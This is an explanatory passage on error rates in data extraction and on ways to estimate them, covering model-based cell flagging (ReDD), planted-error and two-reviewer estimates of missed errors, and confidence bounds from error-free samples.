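People also make many errors when a task requires interpretation. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017) reviewed six studies of researchers who copied results from medical trials into tables. In one study, error rates ranged from 8% to 42%, depending on the outcome and the kind of error. In another, the median error rate was about 25% and hardly varied with experience. In a third, a statistician found errors in half of the published reviews checked, and about 23% of these errors were misinterpretations, such as confusing a standard deviation with a standard error. When a person confuses the two, the misreading is silent because both are ordinary numbers in the same unit, even though the standard error of the mean for a group of 100 patients is a tenth of the standard deviation.

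Error rates are far lower when people only have to enter a value in a known field. *Quantifying Data Quality for Clinical Trials Using Electronic Data Capture* (Nahm, Pieper and Cunningham, 2008) found 14.3 errors per 10,000 fields, or 0.14%. A fair human baseline for interpreting an unfamiliar file is therefore closer to the error rates in the studies of medical reviews, although those studies define error strictly, which makes a direct comparison with a model's score unreliable.

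The rate also depends on what one counts. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* describes a health study in which staff entered the same data twice so that software could compare the two versions. At one site, errors in 2.12% of the values left 44.23% of the participants with at least one wrong value.

In one study in the 2017 review, two people extracting data independently made fewer errors than one person extracting it and another checking the result. The difference was 21.7%, which Mathes and colleagues call a risk difference in the text but a relative difference in the tables. Independent extraction took 49 minutes longer on average. The study covered only 30 trials, but someone who has seen the first answer is plausibly inclined to accept it. If models have the same tendency, a second model should interpret the file before it sees the first model's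 interpretation.

### Finding doubtful cells from inside the model

Reviewing every value twice takes a lot of work, so some systems are designed to select the ones most likely to be wrong. *Relational Deep Dive* (Chao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents ReDD, which builds a table from a collection of documents to answer a question. An open-weight model fills in the cells. For each question, people or a panel of stronger models label 200 sample entries as right or wrong. Small classifiers learn from 50 of these to detect errors from the model's internal states, and the other 150 help set the threshold for flagging a cell. People or stronger models then review the flagged cells.

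On documents made from the Spider databases, Chao and colleagues compared this with two simpler ways of choosing cells to review:

| How the system chose cells to review | Cells right | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 93.8% | 11.6% |
| Disagreement between repeated answers | 94.7% | 16.3% |
| The model's stated confidence | 95.6% | 20.9% |
| The model's internal states | 99.0% | 98.8% |

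Disagreement between repeated answers led to corrections in only about 15% of the wrong cells, which suggests that the model usually repeated its errors. The model's internal states led to corrections in about 84%. In the first row, only 6.2% of cells were wrong or missing, but nearly nine in ten questions got a wrong answer because each answer depended on many cells.

The last row is harder to explain. If 1% of cells were still wrong or missing but only one of the 86 questions failed, most of the remaining errors must have been in cells that didn't affect an answer. Between 1.0% and 2.1% of cells remained wrong or missing on the five datasets, although Chao and colleagues write that errors fall below 1%. Higher accuracy requires much more review. On the Spider documents, reviewing 9.2% of the data gave 97.5% accuracy, and reaching 99.8% required reviewing 31%.

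ReDD has a statistical guarantee that it flags at least a chosen share of errors, but the guarantee depends on the labelled sample resembling the rest of the data and on the labels being correct. If the people or models labelling the sample take every cost to be in dollars when some are in euros, the classifiers will learn to accept the same mistake. The method also requires access to a model's internal states, which providers of closed models normally don't give.

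### Estimating what the reviewers missed

Planted errors can do more than expose a bad reviewer. They can also give an estimate of how many real errors remain. Suppose a company plants 40 errors in a converted dataset, and its reviewers find 30 of them along with 12 real ones. They found 75% of the planted errors. If they also found 75% of the real ones, there were

12 / 0.75 = 16

real errors, and about 4 are still in the data. With only 40 planted errors, the reviewers' true success rate could reasonably be anywhere from 60% to 86%, so the total could be between 14 and 20. Chance in the 12 real findings makes the range wider still.

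The estimate assumes that planted errors are as easy to find as real ones. The same 12 findings mean something very different if real errors are harder to find:

| Share of real errors found | Real errors in total | Still missed |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 16 | 4 |
| 50% | 24 | 12 |
| 25% | 48 | 36 |

Separating the errors by kind helps. Suppose half of the 40 planted errors were wrong digits and half were wrong units:

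| Kind of error | Planted | Planted errors found | Real errors found | Estimated real total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong digit | 20 | 19 | 2 | 2.1 |
| Wrong unit | 20 | 11 | 10 | 18.2 |

The estimate is now about 20 real errors, with 8 missed instead of 4. The combined calculation underestimated the number missed because most of the real errors were of a kind reviewers often overlook.

To test for misreadings, the company has to plant wrong interpretations as well as wrong values. For example, it could record an amount as single dollars where the documentation gives thousands, or swap the destinations of two price fields. It can do this only for fields whose meaning is already known, which reviewers can often look up too. Real misreadings are more likely in undocumented fields, where reviewers have little to go on, so the estimate of missed errors will tend to be too low. The company also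 needs an exact list of the planted errors to remove them afterwards.

Two independent reviewers can provide an estimate of how many errors were missed without any planted errors. Suppose one finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, with 8 in common. The second reviewer found 8 of the first one's 12, or two thirds. If that rate holds for all the errors, the total is about 10 / (2/3) = 15. Together they found 14, so they missed about one. But if both reviewers tend to overlook the same kinds of error, their findings overlap more and the estimate is too low. The estimate also leaves out errors that neither reviewer could have recognised.

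### How many checks, and of what

A review that finds no errors can still put an upper limit on the error rate. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of finding no errors in 300 independent checks is (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 1%, so finding none rules out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit is 3 divided by the number of checks.

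The 1% limit assumes that the reviewer recognises every error. If planted errors show that the reviewer catches 75%, the limit rises to 1.3%. For a reviewer that catches 5%, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, it rises to 19%.

The checks must also be independent, which 300 rows of the same column are not. If a model takes that column to be in dollars, it is right or wrong about all 300 rows at once. Assuming that a misreading always affects a whole column and that columns are independent, three samples of 300 values support very different conclusions:

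| Sample without errors | Interpretations tested | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 rows of one column | 1 | 95% |
| 10 rows from each of 30 columns | 30 | 9.5% |
| 1 row from each of 300 columns | 300 | 1% |

The formula for the panel of judges covers cases in between. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives an equivalent result for votes, which also applies to rows. If errors within a column have a correlation of 0.5, then 300 rows count as 300 / (1 + 299 × 0.5), or about two, independent checks. Checking many rows of one column can still reveal damaged cells or a unit that changes partway down.

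Columns from one supplier are not fully independent either, because they often share conventions such as giving all amounts in thousands. A sample should therefore include many suppliers as well as many fields. Zhang and colleagues had 313 test cases from only 27 source tables, so for the same reason they calculated the uncertainty in their accuracy results by resampling whole tables instead of single cases.

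Even a low error rate per field adds up over a file. If a model silently misreads 1% of fields and a file has 30 independent ones, the chance of at least one silent misreading is

1 − 0.99³⁰ = 26%

If misreadings tend to occur together, fewer files are affected, but each affected file contains more of them.

Reducing the 26% to 5% would require an error rate of about 0.17% per field. Confirming a rate that low would mean checking roughly 1,750 independent fields and finding no errors, which is more than most companies could manage. For a single important file, it is easier to check the interpretation of all 30 fields by asking the supplier or comparing a few values from each field with known records.
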